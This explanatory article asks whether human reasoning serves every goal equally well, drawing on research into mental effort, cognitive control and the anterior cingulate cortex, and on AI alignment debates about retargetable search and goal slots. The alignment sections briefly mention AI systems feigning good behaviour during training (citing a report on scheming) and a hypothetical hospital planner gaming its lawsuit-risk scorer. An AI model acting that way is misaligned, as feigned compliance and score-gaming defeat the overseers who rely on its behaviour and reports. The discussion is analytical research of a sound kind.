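# Effort, attention and interest: does human reasoning work equally well for any goal?

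## Does human reasoning serve every goal equally well?

How well people reason depends on their ability and on how much of it they use for the task. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have studied both, mostly under separate headings such as mental effort, attention, curiosity and bias. People can take up almost any goal, from passing an exam to pricing a bag of onions, and a shared question in this work is whether they reason equally well for each. The answer matters to some theorists of artificial intelligence, who picture a capable mind as a general problem-solver with a replaceable goal and cite humans as an example.

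### One problem, two subjects

A student who once played for a school football team might recognise a statistical effect in football but miss it in theatre. She reads about Harold, a coach who finds every year that two or three boys play brilliantly at the try-outs, but that most of them turn out only somewhat better than the rest. A good explanation is that one practice is a small sample of a boy's play, and a boy who looks brilliant in it has probably played above his usual level, so his later performances tend to be less impressive. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The student then reads about Susan, who directs a student theatre company and has the same experience with brilliant auditions. The same explanation applies, but this time the student attributes the disappointment to jealous colleagues or wasted talent.

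The student is imaginary, but the two problems come from a real experiment. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) gave each of 157 psychology students one of the two problems and five explanations to choose from. Among students who had played organised team sports, 56% chose the statistical explanation of the football problem, compared with 35% of those who had not. On the theatre problem, the figures were 59% for students with acting experience and 29% for the others. The football difference alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the result is clear when the two problems are combined.

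Several things could explain this gap. The student may put less effort into the theatre problem and accept the first explanation that sounds plausible. She may overlook the word "audition" when she would have noticed "try-out". She may know less about theatre, since years of matches have taught her how much a player's form varies from week to week, but she has never sat through a season of auditions. Or she may want a certain answer, perhaps because a friend of hers disappointed a director and she would rather blame the rest of the cast.

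Nisbett and his co-authors favoured knowledge as the explanation, arguing that experience in a field makes the role of chance there easier to see. They also acknowledged that experienced students might have picked up a habit of speech, since people in sport often say "anyone can have a good day". Questionnaire answers cannot show how hard the students thought, so effort and attention remain possible explanations too.

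Each student saw only one version, so the experiment compares different people. Nisbett and colleagues also describe a study in which the same participants answered both kinds of question. Statistical answers made up 41% of responses to questions about things that can be measured objectively, such as abilities and achievements, and 12% of responses to questions about personal preferences and similar matters of judgement. In a follow-up, both kinds of question had the same underlying structure, and a marked difference remained. The researchers conceded that some trained people might think statistical answers less appropriate for matters of taste, in which case part of the difference would not be a failure of reasoning.

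The same research contains evidence for a general ability. Participants who reasoned statistically on one problem were more likely to do so on any other, and they tended to have higher scores on a university entrance test. A short course on sampling improved answers on every type of problem, whichever type the instructor had used for practice. The practice problems resembled the test problems, so the transfer was modest, but it counts against the idea that people use entirely separate reasoning skills for each subject.

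### Goals, search and control

A *goal slot* is a supposed separate part of a mind that holds its goal, which one could replace without changing the mind's abilities. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, calls everything outside the slot the "goal-pursuing engine", which includes knowledge of the world, reasoning about means and ends, and other skills. A *retargetable search* is a planning process that accepts any goal from a wide class and looks for ways to reach it. Route-finding software is a simple example because it accepts any starting point and destination on the map.

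In the discussion under the essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, its author argues that people have reasoning that can serve any goal, because they can take on quite arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them, but grants that most people spend most of their time running on stored answers. Carlsmith places humans "somewhere in the middle" between flexible planners and creatures of brittle habit. Both remarks concern the range of goals a person can accept. They leave open whether people reason equally well for every goal, since someone could accept any goal and still pursue some half-heartedly.

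People turn a goal into performance through *cognitive control*, the processes that keep thought and action on a goal despite habit and distraction. The standard demonstration is the Stroop task, in which participants see a word such as GREEN printed in red and have to name the ink colour. They find this harder than naming the ink colour when it matches the word. They have no such trouble reading the word, whatever its colour, and they also read a mismatched word when nobody tells them what to do with it.

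Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, explain the pattern with a small model. Two pathways lead to speech, one from the written word and one from the colour. Long practice at reading has made the word pathway much stronger, so it determines the response by default. When the participant adopts the goal of naming the colour, a control signal adds support to the colour pathway until it can compete. If the signal is weak, both responses become active, and the participant answers slowly or blurts out the word.

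The participant could already name the colour red, and control changes whether that skill governs the answer. Shenhav and colleagues distinguish the identity of a control signal (which process it supports) from its intensity (how strongly it does so). Two people can both aim to name ink colours and direct control at the right process, yet perform unequally because one exerts it more strongly. *Mental effort* is the exertion of cognitive control, and people usually find it unpleasant. They tend to avoid tasks that demand it and will sometimes give up a reward to do so, which is why Shenhav and colleagues propose that the brain allocates control by weighing its expected benefit against the effort involved.

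The Stroop task can thus be used to separate capacity from deployment. *Capacity* is the best performance a person or system could reach on a task under favourable conditions. *Deployment* is how much of that capacity is used on a given occasion. Suppose a participant can name 60 ink colours a minute when rested and keen, but names 40 on a dull afternoon. Her capacity is still 60, and she has deployed two-thirds of it.

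### Three claims about goals and performance

Performance can then be written as

P = f(C, T, D)

where C is the person's capacity, T the task and D the deployment, running from 0 to 1. Capacity belongs to a person and a task together: someone has one capacity for naming colours and another for long division. The task also decides how much deployment matters. Care pays off in long division and does nothing for the recall of a telephone number that one never learned.

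The goal, g, is missing from this formula, and the disagreement is about where to put it. *Equal deployment* is the claim that people use their capacity to the same degree whatever goal they have adopted. D is then a constant, and g has no place in the formula. Results can still differ. Our student might try equally hard on both problems but do worse on the theatre one because she knows less about theatre.

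*Value-scaled deployment* is the claim that a goal affects the use of capacity only through how much the person values reaching it. If V(g) is that value, then D = d(V(g), T), where d rises with value. Once V(g) is known, it makes no further difference whether the goal is to win a match or to please a teacher. When told that a clever person can turn her mind to anything, people sometimes reply "only if she cares". That reply contradicts equal deployment, but it is consistent with a general problem-solver that can take any goal and uses more of its capacity on goals the person values more.

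*Content-dependent competence* is the claim that performance depends on what the goal is, even between goals the person values equally. In symbols, P can differ between g₁ and g₂ on the same task although V(g₁) = V(g₂). This could happen in several ways. Past rewards might draw attention towards one goal's materials and away from another's. A long-standing interest might have built up knowledge that raises C in one field only. A wish for a certain conclusion might lead a person to check only unwelcome results.

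These three names are specific to this reference, which uses them to sort evidence from fields that seldom share a vocabulary. Psychologists do not use them. Equal deployment and value-scaled deployment cannot both be true unless value makes no difference to effort. Content-dependent competence is compatible with either one when differences in knowledge explain the gap in competence, because the other two are claims about how people use their capacity, not about how they acquired it.

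We can't decide between the claims from a low score alone. If our student solves four theatre problems out of ten, she may have a capacity of four and have used all of it, or a capacity of eight and have used half. The obvious test is to offer her a reward for doing better. If her score rises to eight, she already had the ability but hadn't been using all of it.

*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports on children who sell goods in Indian markets. In Kolkata, undercover buyers asked 201 children for unusual quantities of two goods and paid with a large note. On each of three purchases, at least 95% of the children got the sums right by the second try, and most did them in their heads. Only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit in the form schools use.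 In Delhi, where the children did equally well at the stall, 15% could.

Motivation does not appear to explain this, even though a sale matters to a young trader and a school sum may not. Banerjee and colleagues paid a random part of the Delhi traders for correct answers and the rest a fixed amount, and found no sign that the incentive changed performance. Encouragement from the interviewer lowered the children's measured stress but did not improve their subtraction. The researchers conclude that when children are given a sum in school form, they go back to school methods they never mastered.

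Another of their comparisons fits this account. They asked sums aloud, using the same numbers with and without a concrete situation. The traders did better with the situation (72% correct against 64%), while schoolchildren with no selling experience did slightly worse with it (73% against 78%). Effort alone would not easily explain these opposite effects. An incentive that fails is weaker evidence than one that works, though, because the payment may have been too small to motivate anyone.

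### Matching goals by value

Value-scaled deployment and content-dependent competence make different predictions only when value is held constant. Testing between them requires finding two goals that a person values equally, having the person do the same task for each, and comparing performance.

In one possible test, a volunteer solves anagrams, in some rounds for money she keeps and in others for a donation to an animal shelter. Beforehand, the researcher offers her choices between the two payments and adjusts the donation until she has no preference, for example between £20 for herself and £35 for the shelter. The anagrams are equally hard and come in random order, and her vocabulary is the same in every round. Under value-scaled deployment, her scores for the two goals should be equal, apart from chance. A reliable gap would mean that the content of the goal affected her performance independently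 of its value. Equal scores would be weaker evidence, because a different pair of goals might still produce a gap.

It is hard to match two goals by how much a person values them. If a researcher infers value from effort, the claim that people reason harder about what they value more becomes true by definition, since any drop in effort counts as a drop in value. Value has to be measured some other way, such as by choices made beforehand, and even these may no longer reflect what the person values ten minutes into a tedious task. Wanting a result also differs from enjoying the work that leads to it. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so he can give them to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money but loves the work itself. Carlsmith expects Fred to do the job better because horror and pity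 would distract Bob. He may well be right, though he notes that spies and others do good work for employers they despise. But the example does not separate the two claims, because nothing in it makes Bob and Fred equally eager to do the job well.

Few experiments run the whole test. Many run part of it, and only some of those can change the goal without changing the task.

| Kind of study | What changes | Does the task stay fixed? |
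|---|---|---|
| Payment for performance | The value of success | Yes. This tests equal deployment; the content of the goal hardly varies. |
| Choices between easy and hard work | The task and the pay on offer | No, but the choices give a measure of value that matching needs. |
| Drugs, brain injury and depression | The person's response to reward and effort | Usually. The goal stays fixed too, so these studies bear on mechanism. |
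| Visual search after reward training | Which objects brought reward earlier | Yes, and the old reward can be worthless by the time of the test. |
| Curiosity and memory | How much a person wants an answer | In part. Curious and incurious people can face the same question, but they may differ in what they already know. |
| Long-term studies of interests | Nothing that the researcher controls | No. Interest, practice and knowledge grow together. |
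| Survey experiments on belief | Which conclusion the evidence favours | Yes, if the figures are the same and only the topic or the labels differ. |
| Language models | The instruction or the stated purpose | Yes, and the same system can meet the same problem afresh many times. What "value" means for it is unclear. |

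## Arguments about minds with a replaceable goal

The idea of a mind with a replaceable goal comes mainly from people who worry about how to control advanced AI. They wanted to know what kind of mind long training would produce, and they argued from algorithms, thought experiments and everyday facts about people. For this they had to explain how a person's goals, habits and knowledge fit together, and they disagree about that.

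### General-purpose search

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and explained his view more fully in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). His example is Benito, who helps run the web forum LessWrong. Within a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad in time for Christmas and deal with neighbours who complained about a party. He did most of these jobs only once, and Wentworth, who uses the forum, thinks he did them decently.

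Solving a problem involves learning about the world, searching for a plan and carrying the plan out. Wentworth discusses only the search. He calls a search general-purpose if it can be retargeted to a fairly broad range of problems, though not necessarily every conceivable one.

Such a search usually works by considering one constraint at a time, each of which rules out many plans at once, rather than by thinking up whole plans and rejecting the bad ones. A busy person who needs groceries looks at her diary first, because time is her tightest constraint. She can choose the shop later, since there will be one near wherever she is. Then she remembers that the frozen food has to go straight home, so she picks a slot at the end of the day.

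The search can also solve part of a problem in the same way as the whole. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. This is a smaller problem of the same kind, so the search can call itself with Sacramento as the destination. A search that breaks problems up like this has to accept many different goals, because each subproblem has its own.

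One objection is that efficient search depends on heuristics, or rules of thumb that narrow down the options, and these are usually specialised. If every goal needed its own set, Benito would have had to learn a new set for every job. Wentworth answers that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. One way to produce them is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains and use its solution as a guide to the full one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and a solver can then try the directions that shorten this distance first. The same rule works for other exits. Similarly, a person who is always short of time benefits from settling the time slot first, whether she is planning a meeting or a holiday. Because the same few limits constrain most of what she does, rules built around them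 are useful for most of her goals.

Wentworth expects training to produce this kind of search because it is compact. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network performs well. If a solution needs only some of the parameters, the others can take any value, so many settings of the network give the same solution and training is more likely to find it. When the training problems vary a lot, one general search with a shared stock of heuristics needs fewer parameters than a separate routine for each problem. The core of this argument comes from an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Wentworth adds that a search that constantly calls itself on subproblems, each with a new goal, is easier to encode if its goal can vary.

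He attaches two conditions: the network must be able to represent such a search, and its problems must be varied enough. He also thinks evolution favours compact solutions, so the argument extends to people. This gives a reason to expect general search in the human brain, but he offers no measurement of how compactly the brain stores its methods or how often people use general search.

### Could someone retarget an adult human?

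Wentworth's proposal for AI safety is to "retarget the search". Researchers who could read a network's internal workings would find its concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They would also find the network's search process and set its goal to that concept. They would change only the outermost goal, leaving the system free to set subgoals as before. The plan assumes that the network contains a retargetable search process and concepts that match human ones. Somebody would still have to choose a good target.

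In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked whether someone who fully understood the brain's mechanisms and could edit them could easily do this to an adult human. He expected not. Wentworth answered "basically 'yes'", given the range of jobs that people already take on, but added that the result would be quite unlike a normal person. He reasoned that someone with a single target wired into her search would pursue it single-mindedly, whereas most people seldom use their search much.

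Shah's doubts began with the limits of computation. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might generate ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it generates. Changing the standard for choosing between plans may barely change which ones it generates. A salesman who resolves to become a good listener could judge his options by that new standard and still think almost only of ways to close a sale.

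Wentworth replied that the search could generate suitable heuristics for itself. Shah came to find this a plausible design for a trained system, particularly once he understood the point about subproblems. He still expected real systems to be heavily tuned to the domains they had learned in and to rely less on search, and he said this was why he expected trouble with a human.

Another commenter made a similar objection using the chess program Stockfish. It combines a search, which could in principle serve any aim, with specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. Suppose its programmers wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. It could still search, but it would lose much of its strength, because its judgements about winning would no longer speed up the search and its table of solved endgames would be useless.

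The maze and the chess program suggest opposite conclusions because a new goal changes different things in each. The walls of the maze stay where they were when the exit moves. A new aim in chess changes which positions are good, even though the board and rules stay the same, and much of Stockfish's skill is telling good positions from bad. Wentworth's claim about heuristics is therefore more convincing for some changes of goal than for others. A nurse who moves to another ward is rather like the maze solver with a new exit. A barrister who becomes a mediator is closer to Stockfish. She works with the same law and the same kinds of people, but a remark that would win a case may wreck a settlement.

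The commenter added that people are general problem-solvers too, yet find it much harder to optimise for building large cubes of iron than for gaining status. Someone replied that "fully general" had never meant equally good at every task, and doubted whether such comparisons were possible. The example is also weak because most people want status and don't want iron cubes, so a difference in performance could come solely from how much they value each goal, or from a lifetime of practice at only one of them.

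### The case against goal slots

Some critics doubt that there is a separate goal to replace. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against people because more of the possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. Counting goals this way makes most sense under what they call goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that explains the rest of what it does. On their own view, goal reductionism, a system learns many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and people say it has a goal when that is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. Belrose later described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", since she thinks the counting argument fails whatever one believes about goals.

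One objection to goal slots is that a system that only ever does one job is better off without the flexibility they provide. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who points out that a system ready for any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one. It also can't use methods that exploit the particular structure of its problems, or sacrifice generality to store answers to problems that keep coming up.

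Wentworth's argument about compactness seems to contradict this, but much of the disagreement depends on how varied the problems are. Specialised routines are efficient when the same few tasks recur, and a general search takes less space when they don't. A working life includes both decades of repetition and jobs that come up only once, so we can't tell from either argument how much of a given person's thinking is general.

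Even a system with an explicit goal inside it may not pursue that goal with much ingenuity. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital computer that uses a language model to generate several operation plans. A second program estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the computer picks the plan with the lowest score. Its choice depends on which plans the language model proposes, as in Shah's objection, as well as on its apparent goal of avoiding lawsuits. Belrose and Pope expect that if the computer considered vastly more plans, it would pick ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

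The argument is about AI, and Wentworth questioned in the comments whether it extends to people. He thought the overall point was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, though he found most of the reasoning too confused to be much evidence about either. He argued that training a whole system at once does not prevent separate parts from forming, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they turned out highly modular. He also argued that even if goals reduce to something simpler, they might reduce to a mechanism in the head and not just a pattern in behaviour.

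One of the essay's two authors replied that "modularity" was too vague to be useful and asked for a rigorous definition of search. Wentworth conceded that nobody understood search well enough to give one. He also doubted, with low confidence, that a general search would be the compact solution in the AI architectures of the time. For humans, he relied on the observation that people solve large, unfamiliar problems by dividing them up and applying the same ability to the parts. Many people will recognise this in themselves, but they could still divide up some problems patiently and others carelessly.

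### Shard theory and sudden changes of course

Pope also helped to develop shard theory, an account of human values that has no goal slot either. According to the theory, a growing child learns a model of the world and, attached to it, many separate influences on action, called shards. Each shard forms because acting on it led to reward, and becomes active in particular contexts. At first, a child grabs a lollipop when she sees one. Once she can picture a lollipop in the next room, the same shard makes her more likely to choose a plan to fetch it. Years later, it may even count slightly in favour of a well-paid career, since money buys lollipops.

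Some influences, such as a wish to avoid the dentist, oppose others, and an influence that loses too often may fade. An adult choosing a career compares the futures she can imagine and picks the one her influences together support most. To adopt a new goal, she therefore has to find a plan that enough of her existing influences favour.

Thane Ruthenis, who finds much of the theory convincing, objected in August 2022 that it makes people too rigid. Under the theory, an influence from childhood should outweigh one formed last week. Yet someone who has always given money to local causes may stop doing so after hearing the utilitarian argument that she should do the most good overall. Someone trapped in a surveillance state could work out which values the authorities want to see and display those, suppressing her natural responses. He argues that in such cases deliberate reasoning seems to devise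 a new policy and impose it.

Shard theory can explain some sudden changes without such a process. In another of Ruthenis's examples, a person who likes pork stops eating it after seeing a convincing proof that pigs are sentient. The proof has changed her model of the world, so her long-standing aversion to killing now applies to pigs and outweighs her liking for pork. The surveillance state example is harder to explain this way. Fear for her life gives the captive a motive, but she also has to behave in ways she has never practised, in any situation that might arise. Ruthenis does not consider his examples decisive, and he grants that a deep trauma or love for a child could break through the act.

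To account for such cases, Ruthenis adds a planner, which looks for courses of action that satisfy the person's influences as a whole. It might be a separate mechanism, a coalition of the more sophisticated shards or something in between. If someone who likes to win sits down to play chess, the planner turns that wish into an attempt at checkmate. The planner does not always determine what the person does, because habit sometimes takes over and strong influences can overrule it. He tentatively suggests that willpower may be the resources the planner has for overruling those influences. This resembles Shenhav and colleagues' account of the Stroop task, in which control has to strengthen a weak response against a well-practised one.

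His examples concern how quickly people can change their goals, not how well they then pursue them. The captive may decide within a minute to pose as a loyal citizen, but whether she is convincing will depend on how well she knows the official doctrine and whether she keeps watching her words when tired.

### What happens when the goal changes?

Arguments like these can show that a kind of mind is possible and what else would be true if people had it. Route-finders can search efficiently for a way to almost any destination, while much of Stockfish's strength as a chess player depends on its having one particular aim. Since both kinds of system exist, we can't determine which one people resemble more by reasoning about intelligence in general, and we need predictions about people that could turn out to be false.

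These writers' views have implications for how hard people think and what they notice, though none of them set out to predict either. Suppose our barrister has spent twenty years winning cases and has just become a mediator. The table shows what each view most naturally implies about her first weeks. Belrose and Pope made no claim about people, so the third row extends their view.

| View | Effort | Attention | Knowledge |
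|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose search | The search can serve the new goal as fully as the old. She may use it more than before, because few stored answers fit. | It moves to whatever the new plans require. | Most of it remains useful, because the law and the deadlines are the same. |
| Heuristics tuned to the old goal | The same exertion achieves less. | It stays partly on points that would win a case. | Facts carry over, but her trained judgement has to be rebuilt by practice. |
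| Goals as summaries of behaviour | It depends on which habits the room and the people trigger, whatever goal she announces. | It follows the same habits. | Much of it is tied to courtroom routines. |
| Shard theory | It grows with the strength of the older influences that favour a settlement. | Things that used to bring reward attract it. | Her model of the world carries over, with gaps where she never had a reason to explore. |
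| Shard theory with a planner | It is high at first, because the planner has to overrule old influences. | It follows the new goal until the planner lapses. | As in shard theory. |

People could have general-purpose search whether they use it equally for every goal or more for goals they value more. But Wentworth's remark that people seldom use their search much suggests that how much they use it varies a good deal.

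Shard theory comes close to making value-scaled deployment true by definition. If valuing a goal consists in having influences that support it, the barrister will naturally work harder for goals she values more. The theory also implies a case of content-dependent competence, in what she notices, and this could more easily turn out to be false. She should still notice a weak point in one party's story, the kind that used to win her cases, when it is no use to her, even if she now wants a settlement as much as she ever wanted a verdict.

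Wentworth and Shah differ most clearly over how she would improve. If she relies mostly on general search, her early mistakes should come mainly from missing facts, and a good briefing on mediation should remove many of them. If her skill lies mostly in heuristics for winning, she could memorise the briefing and still keep making a barrister's mistakes for months.

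## A formal model: the expected value of control

How well our barrister does as a mediator will depend partly on how hard she thinks, which the accounts of replaceable goals mostly don't cover. Shenhav and colleagues wrote equations for their idea that the brain weighs the benefit of control against the effort. They call the benefit minus the effort the expected value of control.

### Three equations

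The theory compares control signals that differ in identity and intensity. Someone at her desk could direct control at the report she is writing or at the crossword beside it, and she could do either half-heartedly or with full concentration. Each combination is a candidate signal, and its expected value is

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The *state* is the person's current situation, including how hard the task is and how motivated she feels. The outcomes, numbered by i, are the situations that could follow, such as a right answer or a mistake. Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) is the probability of each outcome if she uses that signal in that state. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results (Σ) gives the expected payoff. Cost(signal) is the cost of exerting control, which rises with the signal's intensity.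 The theory takes this cost as given, and theorists disagree about its source.

A second equation gives the value of an outcome:

Value(outcome) = ImmediateReward(outcome) + γ × maxᵢ [EVC(signalᵢ, outcome)]

The immediate reward can be negative, as with pain or a lost bet. The other term accounts for future rewards by multiplying the expected value of the best control signal available after the outcome (maxᵢ picks the highest value) by γ. This number, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because later rewards count, a dull hour with a verb table can be worth the effort to someone who wants to read Russian novels next year.

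Rats seem to make similar investments. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, rats gave up much of the reward they could have collected early on by guessing quickly, and they learned the task faster. The researchers' analysis suggests that this strategy came close to maximising their total reward.

The third equation is the choice itself:

signal* = argmaxᵢ [EVC(signalᵢ, state)]

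Here argmax selects the signal with the highest value, which is written signal*. That signal stays in place until circumstances change, for example because the person makes a run of errors or a better opportunity arises.

### How reward changes accuracy

For a worked example, suppose a volunteer has to judge whether sums are right or wrong. If she guesses, she gets half of them right. With control of intensity s, her accuracy is 1 − 0.5e^(−s), which starts at 50% and approaches 100% as s grows. A correct answer is worth R to her, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the control costs her s, measured in the same units as the reward. Leaving out the future, the value of intensity s is

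EVC(s) = R(1 − 0.5e^(−s)) − s

She should increase s until the expected reward from a little more control equals the extra effort it takes. This happens when 0.5Re^(−s) = 1, so the best intensity is s = ln(R/2), and her accuracy is then 1 − 1/R. If R is below 2, she should guess.

| Reward for a correct answer (R) | Best intensity (s) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.61 | 90% |
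| 40 | 3.00 | 97.5% |

Her capacity is the same in every row. The reward changes only how much of it she uses, which is the claim of value-scaled deployment. The gains also shrink quickly as the reward grows. Doubling it from 2 to 4 adds 25 percentage points, while quadrupling it from 10 to 40 adds only 7.5. A researcher who compared two goals that both mattered a lot to the volunteer might therefore find almost equal accuracy and wrongly conclude that people try equally hard for everything.

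The volunteer also has to expect her effort to make a difference. Psychologists call this expected efficacy, and the theory includes it in the probabilities. We can add it to the example by writing accuracy as 1 − 0.5e^(−ks), where k is how much each unit of control helps. With R at 10 and k at 1, she chooses an intensity of 1.61 and gets 90% right. If the sums become harder and k falls to 0.5, she tries slightly harder (1.83) but gets only 80% right. If k falls to 0.2, control is no longer worth the effort and she guesses, although she wants the reward as much as before.

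Since she acts on the k she believes in, a mistaken belief that effort is useless would have the same effect. Low effort could therefore mean that a person expects little reward, finds control costly or doubts that it will work. This distinction matters in research on depression, and it complicates the anagram test described earlier. If the volunteer suspects that the donation will never reach the animal shelter, she may try less hard for it than for her own money, even if she values both results equally. The researcher would need to match the two goals on how much she expects her effort to achieve, as well as on how much she values them.

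### Learning what effort is worth

Working out these values afresh for every situation would be slow, and sometimes a person has to suppress an impulse within a fraction of a second. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, proposed that people learn to predict them from features of the situation. In simplified form,

predicted value = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(s, c) − cost(s, c)

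where s is now the situation, c is the control signal, each fᵢ is a feature of the two together and its weight wᵢ is how much that feature has come to count. A clerk may discover that letters from one client repay close reading. The client's name then acquires a large weight, and she concentrates as soon as she sees it. After each experience, the model compares the result with its prediction and adjusts the weights. While it is still unsure of them, it also varies its choices, so it can discover that a neglected strategy works.

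Lieder and colleagues found that this model reproduced the results of five experiments on attention and on tasks like the Stroop task better than two simpler learning models did. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) built an artificial neural network that learned to choose its own computations by weighing the usefulness of each against the resources it required. In simple choices, its strategy was close to the best possible one, so a network can learn roughly the right trade-off without explicitly working through the equations.

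In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) looked for a mistake that a learner should make if it simply adds up features. On each trial, participants chose whether to name a word's ink colour or do the easier task of reading the word. Only one choice paid, and the colour and the word together determined which. Participants first learned that certain colours and certain words each meant that colour naming would pay. The researchers then combined such a colour with such a word, and this time only reading paid. A learner that adds up the features should still choose to name the colour.

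Participants chose colour naming too often on these trials, so they did more of the harder task and earned less. The effect was stronger in groups that saw the single features more often during the second phase, although participants improved as that phase went on.

This result complicates value-scaled deployment. If people learn to associate words and colours with past rewards, a person may work harder for one of two goals that she values equally, because effort on similar material was rewarded before. That would be a case of content-dependent competence, produced by the same learning process that usually directs effort where it is worthwhile.

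### The dispute over the cingulate cortex

Shenhav and colleagues also proposed that the brain makes this choice in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In their account, other regions estimate how good or bad an outcome would be, this region uses that information to select a control signal, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, nearer the side of the head, puts the signal into effect.

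Brain scans give the theory some support. In one experiment, activity in the cingulate rose both when a letter task became harder and when the pay for a block of trials went up. In another, stronger cingulate activity during a demanding task predicted greater avoidance of that task later. Both results fit the theory, but they would also make sense if the cingulate registered difficulty and importance while another region made the choice.

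In 2012, Sheth and colleagues found more direct evidence in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who were about to undergo a cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small part of the region. During surgery, single neurons there responded to conflicting information in a task similar to the Stroop task. People usually respond faster to a conflicting item when the previous item also conflicted, as if the earlier conflict had led them to exert more control. The patients did this before the operation but not afterwards, which suggests that the region helps to cause the adjustment.

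In earlier scanning studies, the cingulate was more active when a conflicting item followed an easy one, but the recorded neurons fired more when it followed another conflicting item. Shenhav and colleagues think the region both detects conflict and chooses how much control to exert, and they suggest that the scans reflected the first function and the neurons' firing the second. They may be right, but because their theory can explain either pattern, finding one of them does little to support it.

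Practice alone could explain the change after surgery. In *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions* (2015), van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues gave the same task to seven students and seven patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, before and after a 23-minute documentary about house building instead of an operation. In the six patients whose results they analysed, the average adaptation effect fell from 73 milliseconds before the film to 9 afterwards, and it disappeared in the students too. Both this study and the surgical one were very small, and van Steenbergen and colleagues do not dispute the recordings from neurons.

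*Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, describes an early series of 32 cingulotomy patients who showed no obvious deficits when tested decades later. This suggests that the region is not indispensable for allocating control, but the finding is hard to interpret. The operation damages only part of the region, and patients might do well when an examiner sets the task but still take on less demanding work by themselves.

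Other theorists explain the same brain activity differently. *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander, 2017) reviews more than a dozen models. In some, the region predicts what will happen and responds when the prediction fails, so errors, conflict and pain activate it because they are unexpected. Another proposal is that it tracks the value of leaving a familiar source of reward to look for a better one. Shenhav and his co-authors replied that such choices activate it because they are difficult. Vassena and colleagues, who have all worked on competing models, also criticized the expected value of control because it was not yet a detailed computational model with falsifiable predictions. The later work on learning partly answers this criticism.

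*Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions supporting effort evaluation* (Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated evaluating a task from preparing for it, two steps that most studies combine. The researchers scanned 41 people during a version of the Stroop task in which they counted words. Before each round, one cue showed its difficulty and pay, and a second cue then told participants to get ready. If the cingulate calculates the value of effort, it should respond to the first cue, but the researchers found no effect of pay or difficulty at that point. After the second cue, the cingulate was more active for high pay than for low pay, but only before hard rounds.

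This fits a region that prepares for effort better than one that weighs whether to make it. But participants had to do every round, so they had no choice when they saw the offer. The cingulate result was also not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and finding no effect in 41 people does not rule one out. The theory could still be right about how people allocate effort even if it is wrong about which part of the brain does it.

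### Effort as a departure from habit

A different mathematical account comes from active inference, a framework in which the brain uses an internal model to predict what it will sense and acts so as to bring about the results it prefers. Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, define effort as the gap between what a person would do by habit and what she does in the present situation. If h(π) is the probability of a course of action π under habit and p(π) is its probability now, a standard measure of this gap is

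effort = Σ p(π) × ln[p(π)/h(π)]

summed over the available actions. Suppose that habit alone would make someone read the word in a Stroop task 65% of the time and name the colour 35% of the time. If she now has to name the colour and is set to do so 95% of the time, the gap is 0.82. Being equally set on reading the word gives a gap of only 0.26.

Shenhav and colleagues require only that the cost of control rises with its intensity, while Maramotti and colleagues tie effort to habit. For the Stroop task, the two accounts make much the same prediction, that a person who cares more about being correct will override the habit more reliably. It is less clear how Maramotti and colleagues' definition would capture the effort of adding up a long column of figures, where no strong habit supplies a wrong answer. They consider their definition consistent with theories that weigh costs against benefits.

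Researchers asked 20 volunteers to do the Stroop task "with maximum exertion" in some runs and "as relaxed as possible" in others. When the volunteers named the colour of a word that spelled a different colour, they took an average of 717 milliseconds when exerting themselves and 859 when relaxed. They were also slightly more accurate when they tried (95.7% against 94.0%). The goal, the task and the volunteers' abilities were the same in both conditions, so the instruction had changed how they used those abilities.

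The researchers then used their model to test whether exertion raises a person's motivation to be correct or weakens the habit of reading. The estimate for motivation was clearly higher in the runs with maximum exertion, but the evidence on habit was inconclusive.

### A goal slot with a budget

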